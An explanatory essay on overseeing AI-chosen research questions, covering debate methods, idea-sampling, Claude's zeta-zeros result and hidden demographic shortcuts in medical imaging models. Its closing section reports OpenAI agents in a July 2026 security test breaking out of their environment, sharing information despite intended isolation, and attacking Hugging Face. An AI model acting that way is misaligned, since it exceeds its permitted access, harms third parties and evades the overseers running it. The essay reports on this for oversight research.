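Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can beat false arguments, on average, with computing effort comparable to Alice's. The effort rises steeply with the number of parts in each division, so that number has to stay small. For a true claim to win, Alice must also be able to answer every question her argument could lead to, and her argument must be *stable*.

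An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only a small doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fairly small number. Suppose that 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those 400 would have to be wrong before the majority was lost, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, there is at most a 4% chance of losing the majority.

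A chain of 100 steps that all have to be right is much less stable. Each step could be 99% likely to be right even though exactly one is always wrong, so the conclusion would always fail. Bob's estimates can't distinguish an obfuscated argument like this from a sound chain of the same length, so the method may reject both. Rejecting a good argument is safer than accepting a bad one, but some true answers may have no stable argument that Alice can find.

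The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability. The theorem is about idealised players, so it doesn't show that real models would learn to play this way or that people would judge the final step correctly.

### Debating which question to ask

Debate can help a judge who doesn't know the answer, but all these methods start from a question that somebody has already stated. In Irving and colleagues' rules, the first step is to show the question to both debaters. The judges in the experiments also received a question or problem, along with one or more possible answers.

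A debate can raise questions that the judge would not have thought of. Irving and colleagues imagine a traveller judging a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller may never have thought about passports, but can see at once why they matter.

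Overseers could start with a broader question, such as "What should we be asking about this system?" Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, would each propose a question and argue for it. Irving and colleagues argue that if a traveller choosing where to go can rank any two destinations, Alice has to name the best one, because otherwise Bob can win by naming a better one. Similarly, if overseers could reliably rank any two questions, the debate should produce the best one that either system can think of.

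A critic rewarded for finding important questions that nobody had asked might have helped with the gravitational-wave detectors that worked only at the tested frequencies. It could have asked how they performed at the frequencies in between. The physicists would have seen why the question mattered, and a calculation would have answered it.

Other important questions are much harder to recognise. Mathematicians in 1750 did not have the theory of complex functions that connects the zeros of the zeta function with the prime numbers. Someone who proposed the Riemann hypothesis to them as the most important question about primes would have had to teach them that theory first. A judge who lacks the necessary concepts would probably prefer a more familiar question.

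The method would also reward whichever question the judge found more impressive. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the critic sometimes raised trivial ambiguities in the wording of a problem, but the researchers could compare the judge's verdicts with the right answers. A debate about which question matters most has no answer key, so the overseers might think the method was working well even if the systems had learned to propose alarming but unimportant questions.

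Both debaters are also usually copies of the same model. If that model never generates a question, neither debater will raise it, and either can win without doing so.

Researchers could test whether a debate about which question to ask helps people recognise problems they would otherwise miss. They could hide a serious flaw in a long technical report, have some people read such a debate, and then ask everyone what they would want to know about the report. The debate would have helped if the people who read it asked the question that exposed the flaw more often than the others did. But researchers can only hide a flaw they already know about. When nobody knows what the important question is, people may find out whether a proposed question was worth asking only after someone has spent months or years trying to answer it.

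## Research questions chosen by machines

In every case so far, people had asked the question before a machine answered it. AI systems now also propose their own questions. An overseer then has to judge whether a question is worth asking before there is an answer to check. The overseer also has to notice when a system has replaced the question people gave it with a different one.

### A search for ideas nobody is likely to combine

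When people ask language models for new research ideas, the models tend to suggest variations on what is already popular. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes a search method designed to avoid this. The paper calls an idea *cognitively available* to a research community if many of its members, given their past work, are in a position to propose it. The method looks for "alien" directions, which make sense given what is known but which no existing group of researchers is likely to propose.

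The method, *alien sampling*, has four steps:

1. **Break papers into ideas.** The researchers collected 16,068 papers about language models from 2017 to 2025. An AI model summarised each paper's methods and split the summary into short statements, each describing one technique or insight. Grouping similar statements from different papers left 273 recurring ideas. A typical paper contains three or four of them.
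2. **Score how well ideas fit together.** A small model learned which ideas appear in the same paper by predicting each idea on a paper's list from the ones before it. A set of ideas is coherent if this model finds the combination likely.
3. **Score whether anyone would combine them.** Another model learned from the ideas each author had used. In training, it saw part of an author's list and had to pick out a missing part from among other authors' ideas. To score a new set, it finds the ten authors whose past work is closest and takes the median closeness. Using ten authors matters because the most wide-ranging one had used 145 of the 273 ideas, and could have made almost anything look familiar.
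4. **Rank the combinations.** The program scores all 3,353,896 possible sets of three ideas, and a language model turns the best 300 into short research proposals.

The ranking formula is

F = (1 − β) × z_C + β × z_U

z_C measures how well the set fits together, and z_U measures how unlikely researchers are to propose it. Both are in standard deviations above or below the average set. The weight β runs from 0, where only fit counts, to 1, where only unlikeliness counts. Artiles and colleagues chose 0.7 after comparing the proposals that different weights produced. An AI judge found the proposals produced at 0.8 less coherent than ones built from random ideas.

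Consider two invented sets. One combines three popular techniques: having a model write out its reasoning, sampling several answers, and taking a vote among them. These fit together very well (z_C = 2), but many researchers already work on all three (z_U = −1). The other set combines hidden watermarks in generated text, training on data that never leaves its owner's computer, and compressing long documents. These fit only slightly better than average (z_C = 0.5), but hardly anyone works on all of them (z_U = 2). At a weight of 0.7, the scores are

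popular set: 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.1

unusual set: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.55

so the unusual set ranks much higher. At a weight of 0.2 the order reverses, with 1.4 for the popular set and 0.8 for the unusual one. The formula has no minimum for coherence, so a set that fits together badly could still win by being unusual enough. In practice the top 300 mostly fitted together well.

### Ratings, and a test on later papers

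Ten people with postgraduate degrees in computer science or machine learning each rated one proposal from each of four sources. The alien proposals and those from Claude Opus 4.7 tied on overall quality, at 4.03. Proposals built from random ideas scored 3.75, and Gemini's scored 3.68. The raters found the alien proposals the most novel and feasible, and Claude's the most coherent and promising.

With only ten ratings per source, these differences could easily be due to chance. Oddly, random combinations did nearly as well as the rest. The same Claude model wrote up all the proposals, so the raters may partly have been rewarding its ability to make any three ideas sound like a plan.

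The alien sampler's clearer advantage is variety. Its 300 ideas amounted to about 225 distinct ones, on a measure that discounts overlap. When the researchers asked Claude for one idea at a time, its 300 ideas amounted to about 57. Asking Claude for all 300 at once raised its figure to 198, which closed most of the gap.

Ideas can also lose variety after someone has approved them. An automated research system developed ten ideas from each source into reports. Two of Claude's ten ideas were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, but eight of the ten resulting reports were. None of the alien ideas shifted toward interpretability.

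The researchers also tested whether their scores could predict future papers. They rebuilt the whole system from papers published before 2025, which gave 191 ideas and about 1.14 million possible sets of three. They then checked how many of the 10,000 top-ranked sets appeared in 2025 papers. A set counted as strictly new if its three ideas had never appeared together in an earlier paper in the collection.

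| Weight β | All 2025 sets found (of 2,424) | Compared with chance | Strictly new sets found (of 1,411) | Compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 762 | 35.9× | 29 | 2.35× |
| 0.4 | 453 | 21.4× | 40 | 3.24× |
| 0.6 | 31 | 1.5× | 16 | 1.3× |

The higher figure, 35.9, comes from a weight of zero, where the search ignores availability. Of the 762 sets it found, 733 had already appeared together in earlier papers, so the coherence score is good at predicting that researchers will continue their existing work. The 3.24 is more relevant to finding new questions. It suggests that some weight on unavailability helps, though 40 out of 1,411 is still less than 3%.

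The search used a weight of 0.7 to produce the 300 proposals, and neither figure covers that weight. The search does little better than chance at 0.6 and finds nothing at 0.9, so it probably does poorly at 0.7 too. That isn't necessarily a fault, because a combination appears in a 2025 paper only if somebody thought of it. A method that found questions nobody would ask ought to fail this test, but so would one that produced nonsense. Someone has to pursue the questions and see whether they produce useful results to tell the two apart, and Artiles and colleagues expect evidence of that kind to take years.

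### Agents that frame their own questions

The alien sampler proposes questions, and people choose among them. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), an AI agent made that choice too. A person set a broad area in a sentence or two, and the agent wrote candidate questions, picked one, carried out the study and wrote a paper.

The agent followed a written procedure. It started from at least six technologies that had first become possible around 2024 or later, and worked out what each one could do. It then looked for fields outside computer science where someone had been unable to judge something without that ability. From this it wrote at least twelve questions and put them through six checks. In one check, it considered whether the answer would follow from the definitions alone. In another, it identified which decision each possible answer would change, and in which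 direction. A different AI model criticised the best five questions, and the agent chose one.

Each of the five runs that Fujimura reports produced a finished paper without research advice from people. AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near the standard of a conference workshop. Fujimura reports no human expert's opinion of the papers, so it is hard to say whether the questions were worth asking.

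Thirteen earlier development runs show how much influence the person kept. When the field was set to computer science, the agents mostly chose topics such as caches and document retrieval. In one run, seven of the fifteen candidate questions were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicates. Fujimura thinks the agent took its topics from its own working conditions, because its instructions limited how much computing it could use.

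Fujimura then removed the field and suggested societal problems that could be studied with open data. In the next run, 14 of 15 candidates were about societal problems, and the agent studied how water agencies monitor PFAS, a group of long-lasting pollutants, in drinking water. Other instructions also changed between runs, so these are not controlled comparisons, but they suggest that people can steer a system's questions with one sentence, even without meaning to.

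The procedure also made the questions easier to oversee. The agent had to discard or revise any question that relied on AI judgements nobody could check against public data. It also had to say what decision the answer would affect, which an overseer can verify. For example, if a study is supposed to change how a water agency takes its samples, the overseer can ask the agency whether it would. However, the agent also throws out hard-to-check questions that may be important.

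### Claude's result on the zeros of the zeta function

In the summer of 2026, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The attempt, made some months before the machine-checked proof, failed, but Claude answered a different question. According to Anthropic, Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 sub-agents, copies of the model with their own instructions. They proved that at least 67.2% of the non-trivial zeros lie on the vertical line where the hypothesis places all of them. The previous record was 41.6%.

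Even a result of 100% would not have proved the hypothesis, as Howlett explains, so this is not two thirds of a proof. There are infinitely many zeros, so there could be exceptions that make up 0% of the total. Square numbers, for example, make up 10% of the first hundred whole numbers and 0.1% of the first million, and their share keeps falling towards zero, but there are infinitely many of them.

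The change of question happened in stages. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found*, an annotated transcript, follows one sub-agent whose instructions were to limit how many zeros could lie off the line. Within an hour it had concluded that the approach was useless, because the quantity it was supposed to use was zero in every range it could compute. It then reversed the argument and showed that at least half the zeros lie on the line. Its instructions had mentioned a result of this kind as a possible prize but had not suggested this method. Sumner then wrote "Push it to ⅔", and another sub-agent raised the proportion to two thirds.

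For decades, mathematicians had been asking what share of the zeros lie on the line. They had also found most of the approach Claude used. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery showed that if the hypothesis is true, at least two thirds of the zeros are *simple*, meaning they count only once. (The expression x − 3 has a simple zero at 3, while (x − 3)² has a double zero there, which counts as two.) His argument counts pairs of zeros at the same height on the plane, including each zero paired with itself.

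If there are 900 zeros, Montgomery's result allows at most about 1,200 pairs. If every zero were simple, there would be 900 pairs, which leaves 300 to spare. A double zero counts as two zeros and makes 2 × 2 = 4 pairs, so it uses up two spare pairs, or one per zero. Triple zeros use up more per zero. So at most 300 of the 900 zeros can be multiple, and at least 600 must be simple.

Goldston and Suriajaya (2025), in *Zeta zeros on the critical line*, asked what happens to this count when the hypothesis is not assumed. A zero off the line has a mirror image at the same height on the other side, so the two make four pairs, just as a double zero does. Every zero that is multiple or off the line therefore uses up at least one spare pair, which leaves at least 600 of the 900 both simple and on the line.

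This step is easy once someone has suggested it. But Goldston and Suriajaya write that for 50 years nobody, including Goldston, seems to have thought seriously about Montgomery's proof without the hypothesis. They blame a "mental block" about taking seriously the possibility that the hypothesis was false.

One obstacle remained, because the limit of 1,200 pairs itself depended on the hypothesis or on something close to it. Claude found a way around this, which it sets out in its own paper, *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026). It arranged information about the zeros in a matrix, a square grid of numbers, and worked out two totals without assuming the hypothesis. In the example, the numbers on the diagonal add up to about 900, and the squares of all the entries add up to about 1,200. Claude then proved an inequality which implies that the number of simple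 zeros on the line is at least

4 × 900 − 2 × 900 − 1,200 = 600.

A refinement raises two thirds to 67.25%.

The proof of the full hypothesis in November superseded this result by showing that all the non-trivial zeros are on the line. At least 70.37% of them are also simple, which Goldston and Suriajaya list as a consequence of the hypothesis.

### How Claude reported the change

Claude was assigned the Riemann hypothesis but ended up working on the share of zeros on the critical line. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* recounts that while a sub-agent was drafting the paper, Sumner asked whether it proved or disproved the hypothesis. Claude replied, "Neither. Flatly, unambiguously." The question suggests that Sumner could not easily tell from the work and was relying on Claude to say.

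Claude was also cautious about whether the result was right. When the sub-agent first claimed that half the zeros were on the line, the coordinating copy thought the claim was probably wrong. It sent the argument to three more copies and told them to find the error without reading one another's reports. A later reviewer put the chance that the two-thirds result held without extra assumptions at about 40%. Claude recorded the result as a candidate that only copies of itself had reviewed, and told Sumner, "The next reader should be a person." The published paper has a section on what the results do not show.

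Alpöge and Furman (2026), two mathematicians at Anthropic, then verified the proof and posted a version under the same title. They state in it that Claude discovered and wrote the argument and that they take responsibility for the content. Two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Goldston, also examined the paper, and Claude worked with another Anthropic employee on a formal proof in Lean. In September, *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros* (2026) recovered the same bounds and added two further estimates, which suggests that others could follow the result and build on it.

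So a system can change its problem, say so, and explain the new problem well enough for experts to judge it. But one case is limited evidence. Claude wrote the account of its own work from the logs, and nobody edited it. Anthropic also published transcripts, but they leave out the model's private reasoning, so readers can see what Claude reported but not why.

It was also fairly easy for Claude to be honest here. It had broken a record that mathematicians cared about, so it could admit that it had solved a different problem without looking like a failure. A system with nothing good to report would have more reason to hide that it had changed the problem.

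### Who should choose the problems

In *The Future of Fundamental Science Led by Generative Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues (2023) want machines to choose many more of the research questions. They think people should at first guide AI towards meaningful research, then let it explore parts of science that people might never reach. They argue that human scientists are biased in choosing topics, and that some areas may be too difficult for people to advance alone. They accept that people and machines may be more productive working together, but worry that restricting AI to human interests would rule out exploration that people would eventually have valued.

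Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that today's systems are not ready to choose research questions. Their example is the search for better solid materials for batteries. An AI system can propose materials that conduct ions well, but someone first has to decide whether conductivity currently matters more than, say, ease of manufacture. That depends on what is holding the field back and what laboratories can test.

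They also think AI tools make people worse at choosing research problems, by drawing them towards those with plenty of data and a convenient score. They cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6%. In their own experiment, 12 leading models tended to suggest similar hypotheses, much as Claude and Gemini did in the alien sampling study.

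Bisht and colleagues want future systems to learn to choose research questions. They exempt mathematics from their criticism because a proof checker can quickly show when a system is wrong. Andrew Sutherland told Howlett that the zeta result is further evidence that AI can do interesting research "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it." That seems fair, although Claude's question already had a long history and Sumner set the final target.

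Ross King, a co-author of Zenil's who built early robot scientists, expects AI to transform science. But in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) still rates humans as better at identifying questions that are important and not merely tractable.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to if machines suggest questions and people decide which ones to pursue. The alien sampler would fit this arrangement. A good reason to keep a person involved is that, as Artiles and colleagues warn, their availability score cannot distinguish combinations of ideas that researchers have never thought of from those they avoid as dangerous. In a field such as virology, a search for neglected combinations could turn up the ones researchers have deliberately avoided.

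But people can only make these decisions well if they keep the necessary expertise. Ting and colleagues worry that scientists who hand over daily research will lose the ability to find problems, and the same concern applies to judging a machine's questions. Goldston had worked on these zeros for years and was able to examine Claude's paper at short notice. Sumner could start the project without that knowledge but could not have assessed the result. If mathematicians left such questions to machines, fewer people would eventually have Goldston's expertise.

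None of these studies measures that loss. The shrinking range of topics shows that scientists are asking a narrower set of questions, but not that they have become unable to ask others. As a simple precaution, scientists could write down their own questions before looking at a system's suggestions. This would keep them in practice and let them see whether the system had added anything.

### Explaining a question nobody asked

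A question nobody would have asked may still be easy to explain. Nobody asked Goldston and Suriajaya's question for 50 years, but a paragraph is enough to explain it to someone who has followed Montgomery's count. People already had every concept they needed to understand the question, but they missed it because of what they took for granted.

Alien sampling produces questions of this kind by design, because it can only recombine published ideas. Someone who knows about watermarks, private training data and document compression can understand a proposal to combine them, even if they would never have thought of it.

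The sampler picks a set of three ideas because it scores well for fit and unlikeliness, and neither score measures whether the resulting question is worth asking. A language model writes a proposal around the ideas only after they have been chosen, so the reasons it gives for pursuing the question played no part in the choice. Researchers can still judge those reasons on their merits, as they would a colleague's.

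The sampler cannot propose a question that depends on an idea missing from its list of 273. If a machine needed a new concept to state its question, people would have to learn the concept first, and these studies do not show whether they could.

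## Medical images in which models detect what doctors cannot see

People can also miss a question because they assume nobody could answer it. Any eye doctor would understand what it means to ask whether a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, shows a man's eye or a woman's. But doctors knew of no visible difference, so they had no reason to ask. Neural networks could tell very accurately, and other networks could predict a patient's recorded race from X-rays. This is a problem for oversight because a model built to find disease may also detect and use such information, and the doctor who reviews its output has no way to notice.

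### Sex from a photograph of the retina

The discovery came out of research on heart disease. Doctors estimate a patient's risk from facts such as age, sex, smoking and blood pressure, but medical records are often incomplete. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018) tested whether a retinal photograph could supply the missing facts. The researchers trained neural networks on photographs from 284,335 patients in UK Biobank, a British research project, and EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. They tested the networks on about 13,000 other patients.

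The networks predicted sex with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97. This means that if one man's photograph and one woman's were chosen at random, the model would give the man's a higher score 97% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would reach 1.

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023), 26 ophthalmologists looked at 100 pairs of photographs, each with one man's eye and one woman's, and tried to pick the man's. They were right 51.6% of the time, which is no better than guessing. AUC here is the probability that a model ranks a random man's photograph above a random woman's, so a model with an AUC of 0.97 on those images would have got about 97 of the 100 pairs right.

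Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020) that nobody had yet replicated the result. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* replicated it a year later, with an AUC of 0.93 on UK Biobank photographs. On 252 photographs from a different eye clinic, that model was right 78.6% of the time. It did much worse when disease affected the fovea, the part of the retina that gives the sharpest vision, which suggests that part of the cue is there.

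To find the cue, Poplin and colleagues also trained simpler networks that highlight the regions a prediction depends on. They showed ophthalmologists 100 highlighted photographs without telling them what the network was predicting. When the network was predicting sex, the highlighted area was mostly the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. This narrowed the search to a region but did not identify the feature the network was using.

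### Race from X-rays and scans

Research on race started from a known disparity. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* reported in 2021 that models reading chest X-rays wrongly classified patients from under-served groups as healthy more often than other patients. One possible explanation was that the models could recognise race, but most radiologists believed that X-rays don't show it.

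In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race, which the researchers treat as a social category and not a biological one. Their three collections of chest X-rays covered about 209,000 patients. The models reached AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99, and stayed above 0.9 on X-rays from a collection not used in training. Models also predicted race from chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96) and, less accurately, from mammograms (0.81).

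There is less evidence about what doctors can do here than for the retina. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in an MIT article that radiologists cannot detect self-reported race from a chest X-ray. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* did compare radiologists with a model, and found that the model detected significantly more demographic information.

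Gichoya and colleagues then tried to work out what the models were using:

| Information available | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Whole chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |
| Body-mass index only | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses only | up to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build combined | 0.65 |
| X-ray without its brightest areas, such as bone | 0.94–0.96 |
| X-ray with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred X-ray | 0.64–0.72 |

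Patients' recorded characteristics explain only a little of the result. The signal is also spread across the image. In most cases, a model that saw one ninth of the X-ray did almost as well as one that saw all of it. Models did better than chance even on images shrunk to four by four pixels.

In one test, a filter removed broad shapes from the X-rays and kept only fine texture. With strong filtering, the radiologists on the team could not tell that the pictures were X-rays, but models trained on them still predicted race well. The researchers could not isolate the features responsible.

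This ability varies by type of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos. They were worse at predicting race, did not transfer well between hospitals, and seemed to rely on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

### A second problem that a reviewer cannot see

Suppose a hospital uses a model to find glaucoma, an eye disease that is more common in older people. In the training photographs, the patients with glaucoma were mostly older than the healthy ones, so the model can score well partly by recognising old eyes. The pursued problem is then partly to estimate age, although the assigned problem is to find glaucoma.

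An ophthalmologist reviewing the model's output might see that it has flagged a healthy 75-year-old. The doctor may correct what looks like an ordinary false alarm, or may defer to the model, as reviewers often do. Nothing in the photograph shows that the patient's age caused the mistake, and the doctor could suspect this only if they knew that a model can read age from a retina.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, looked for signs that disease models use such information. They trained 3,456 models to detect disease in chest X-rays from Boston. They then kept the part of each model that turns an image into a set of numbers, called *features*, and trained a new final layer to predict age, sex or race from them. The features contained a good deal of demographic information, although the models had been trained only to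 detect disease.

The models that encoded more about patients' age or race also had more unequal error rates. When models classified X-rays as free of disease or not, the correlation between how well their features predicted age and the gap in how often they missed disease in old and young patients was 0.82. For race and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the correlation was 0.71.

A correlation like this doesn't prove that the models use the information, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, describe earlier work by Ben Glocker and colleagues in which a model for chest disease encoded about as much racial information as one trained only on everyday pictures. This suggests that learning to find disease added little or no racial information, so the model may not have been using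 race as a shortcut.

### Shortcuts and real signs of disease

To test whether a model uses demographic information, researchers often delete the part of its features that tracks age and sex, retrain a simple disease classifier on the rest, and measure how much accuracy falls. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, points out that accuracy may fall because the model was using age as a shortcut, or because the disease changes the eye in some of the same ways as ageing, in which case deleting the signs of age also deletes signs of disease.

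To tell these apart, Sharma paired each diseased patient with a healthy one of nearly the same age and, where possible, the same sex, so that age and sex would not help predict who was ill. If deleting information about age and sex still reduces accuracy, the model must have been using signs of disease that resemble those of age or sex.

Sharma applied this test to six models that read retinal photographs or chest X-rays. Deleting age and sex reduced accuracy in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, by up to 0.09 AUC. After matching, the loss was too small to detect in any of them. For enlarged hearts, matching on age alone left a small loss that looked like a real biological effect, but this loss disappeared when Sharma also matched on sex.

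This is good evidence of shortcuts, but the test could miss a modest biological overlap. Sharma checked the test by adding an artificial overlap to one retinal model's features. With this overlap, deletion reduced performance by 0.081 instead of 0.022 in the ordinary test, but by only 0.004 in the matched test, just below the 0.005 that Sharma treats as detectable.

Monitoring only accuracy can miss worrying changes in a model's behaviour. When Sharma trained a retinal model further on a small glaucoma dataset, its AUC didn't change, but its glaucoma scores tracked age in healthy eyes nearly twice as strongly as before.

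### How the X-ray was taken

*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) showed that part of the racial signal comes from how hospitals take the image. Gichoya and colleagues had presumed that, in two of their collections, the way images were taken did not depend on race. According to Sutariya and Petersen, one of the main factors is the view, or whether the X-rays pass through the chest from front to back or back to front. Hospitals often use the front-to-back view for patients who are too ill to stand. If this happens more often in one racial group, the view is a clue to race even though it isn't a feature of the patient's body.

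Sutariya and Petersen also mention a study that predicted race from only the number of pixels of each shade of grey. These counts could reflect the machine's settings, the patient's build, or both.

The threshold used to turn a model's scores into decisions also matters. Suppose a model scores patients from 0 to 100 and flags everyone who scores at least 50. In group A, three healthy patients score 20, 30 and 40, and two sick ones score 60 and 70. In group B, every score is 15 points higher. The model ranks every sick patient above every healthy one in both groups, so its AUC is 1 in each. But it wrongly flags one of the three healthy patients in group B, who scores 55, and none in group A. Raising the threshold to 65 for group B would fix this without retraining the model.

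Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found much the same pattern in 117 chest X-ray models. Within each of two American hospitals, no model differed significantly between racial groups in AUC. But the rate of false alarms differed significantly in 107 models at the Boston hospital and 54 at Stanford. The typical gap between the highest and lowest groups was 12 false alarms per 100 healthy X-rays in Boston and 6 at Stanford. ("Healthy" here means without the condition the model was looking for.)

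The pattern did not depend on how the researchers had trained the underlying network. It appeared even when that network's settings were random and only the classifier on top of it had learned from X-rays. This makes it less likely that the gaps come from something particular that a network learns about race. However, a difference that isn't statistically significant may still exist, and Lotfinia and colleagues did not try to establish the cause of the gaps.

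### Attempts to remove the signal

The simplest remedy is to show the model less of each image. Sutariya and Petersen cropped X-rays to a box around the lungs before training a disease model. At an outside hospital, the AUC for predicting race from the model's features fell from 0.623 to 0.593, while the model's accuracy at finding disease barely changed. Blacking out everything outside the lungs lowered the AUC for race further, to 0.566, but made the model clearly worse at finding disease and left the average difference in accuracy between racial groups about the same. At the hospital where the model was trained, neither method made race significantly harder to predict.

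Even the starting figure of 0.623 is far below the 0.94 or more that Gichoya and colleagues reported. Their models had been trained to predict race, so those figures show how much information about race the images contain. A disease model may keep only a little of it. Sutariya and Petersen had also taken precautions from the start, including training on randomly rotated and flipped images. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that altering training images in such ways makes race harder to detect and improves fairness.

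Yang and colleagues tested methods that correct for demographic shortcuts during training. The methods could nearly close the gaps at the hospital that supplied the training data, usually with little loss of accuracy, but a model that was fair there was not reliably fair elsewhere. In five of 16 combinations of disease and demographic group, models that were fairer at the first hospital tended to be less fair at others. Choosing the models that encoded the least demographic information led to fairer results at other hospitals, on average, than choosing the models that were fairest at the first. Yang and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration does not require developers to test medical AI at outside hospitals. The agency had approved 671 AI devices for radiology by May 2024, according to MIT.

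### Teaching people to see the difference

The hidden problem is easy to explain. Any doctor can understand the statement "This model can tell men's eyes from women's" because everyone already knows the concepts. Explaining how the model does it is much harder.

Delavari and colleagues made the most direct attempt. They proceeded in five steps:

1. They trained a network to tell sex from 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes. With so few photographs, its AUC was only 0.73 on new images from the Vancouver hospital that had supplied some of them.
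2. They studied which regions the network relied on, and had it alter photographs to look more male or more female. The "male" versions gained vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc.
3. From this they wrote down 14 specific guesses, for example that men's retinal vessels have more branches.
4. They measured these features in 100 new photographs, where nine of the guesses held up, and then in 400 more, where five did. On average, men's eyes had longer vessels with more branches and more junctions, more vessel cover in one quarter of the retina, and a darker area around the optic disc.
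5. They taught these features to the 26 ophthalmologists in about 15 minutes, including 50 practice pairs with feedback.

The ophthalmologists' accuracy rose from 51.6% to 65.9%. A group of 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs improved just as much, so the ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage. The task is apparently quite easy to learn once someone knows what to look for.

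The differences are small, though, which helps explain why nobody had noticed them. The men's eyes had about 349 vessel junctions on average and the women's 333, with a lot of overlap. Someone shown one eye of each sex who always picked the one with more junctions as the man's would be right only about 58% of the time.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the explanation. Everyone received both the description and the practice, so some people may have learned from the feedback alone. A third group given only the practice would have settled this. The experiment shows that the features are real, but not that the network uses them.

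The trained ophthalmologists came fairly close to Delavari and colleagues' network, which would get about 73% of such pairs right. Nobody has explained how the best networks reach 97%. The introduction to *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) still describes the features behind their predictions as elusive. I know of no comparable success in teaching people to read race from X-rays.

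### Finding hidden problems by testing many patients

In both cases, researchers found the problem by running a test on thousands of labelled images. Doctors who looked at such images every day, one patient at a time, had not found it.

The same approach can show whether a disease model treats groups unequally, even if nobody knows what cue it uses. Suppose a model wrongly flags 22% of healthy patients in one group and 10% in another, a gap like the typical one in Boston. An auditor who compared 140 healthy patients from each group would have about an 80% chance of detecting it. For the same chance of detecting a gap half that size, the auditor would need nearly 500 from each. The auditor has to know which patients were really healthy and which group each belongs to. Gichoya and colleagues therefore want medical image collections to include self-reported race where possible.

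Auditors don't always need access to the model. Sharma suggests checking whether a model's disease scores rise with age among people who don't have the disease. If the scores do rise, a real link between age and the disease cannot explain the rise, because none of these people have it.

Comparing a model's error rates between patient groups can mislead. In Lotfinia and colleagues' combined data, one model wrongly reported a collapsed lung in 34 of 100 X-rays of Asian patients and in 11 of 100 X-rays of Hispanic or Latino patients. But most of the Asian patients came from Stanford and all the Hispanic or Latino patients came from Boston, so differences between the hospitals may explain part of the gap.

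Software can help find shortcuts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) aims to show where in an image a model finds a shortcut, including cues that people cannot see. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) combines 13 methods of detecting shortcuts in a model's features. The methods often give conflicting results, and three always report a shortcut.

Auditors can look beyond age, sex and race. Lotfinia and colleagues also compared patients by type of insurance, and found significant differences in false alarms in all 117 chest X-ray models. Some of this probably reflects age, since most X-rays of Medicare patients were of people over 60. A hospital could run the same comparison for every item in its records, such as the scanner used or the time of day, without suspecting anything in particular. But if a model relied on something that nobody had recorded, the hospital would have no labels to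 test it against.

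## Agents that worked on a different problem from the one they were given

Agents built on language models usually leave a long written record, because they write out their reasoning and developers record what they do, whereas a disease model that relies on a patient's age leaves no written trace of doing so. Even so, when several hundred OpenAI agents spent days in July 2026 on a problem nobody had given them, the people running the test did not know. The problem itself was easy to understand.

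### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises. In each one, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a short piece of data, the *flag*, as proof. Under the instructions, any other route would count as a failure. ExploitGym's developers estimate that about 30–40% of the exercises are impossible because the specified weakness does not lead to the flag.

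The agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had shared information with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

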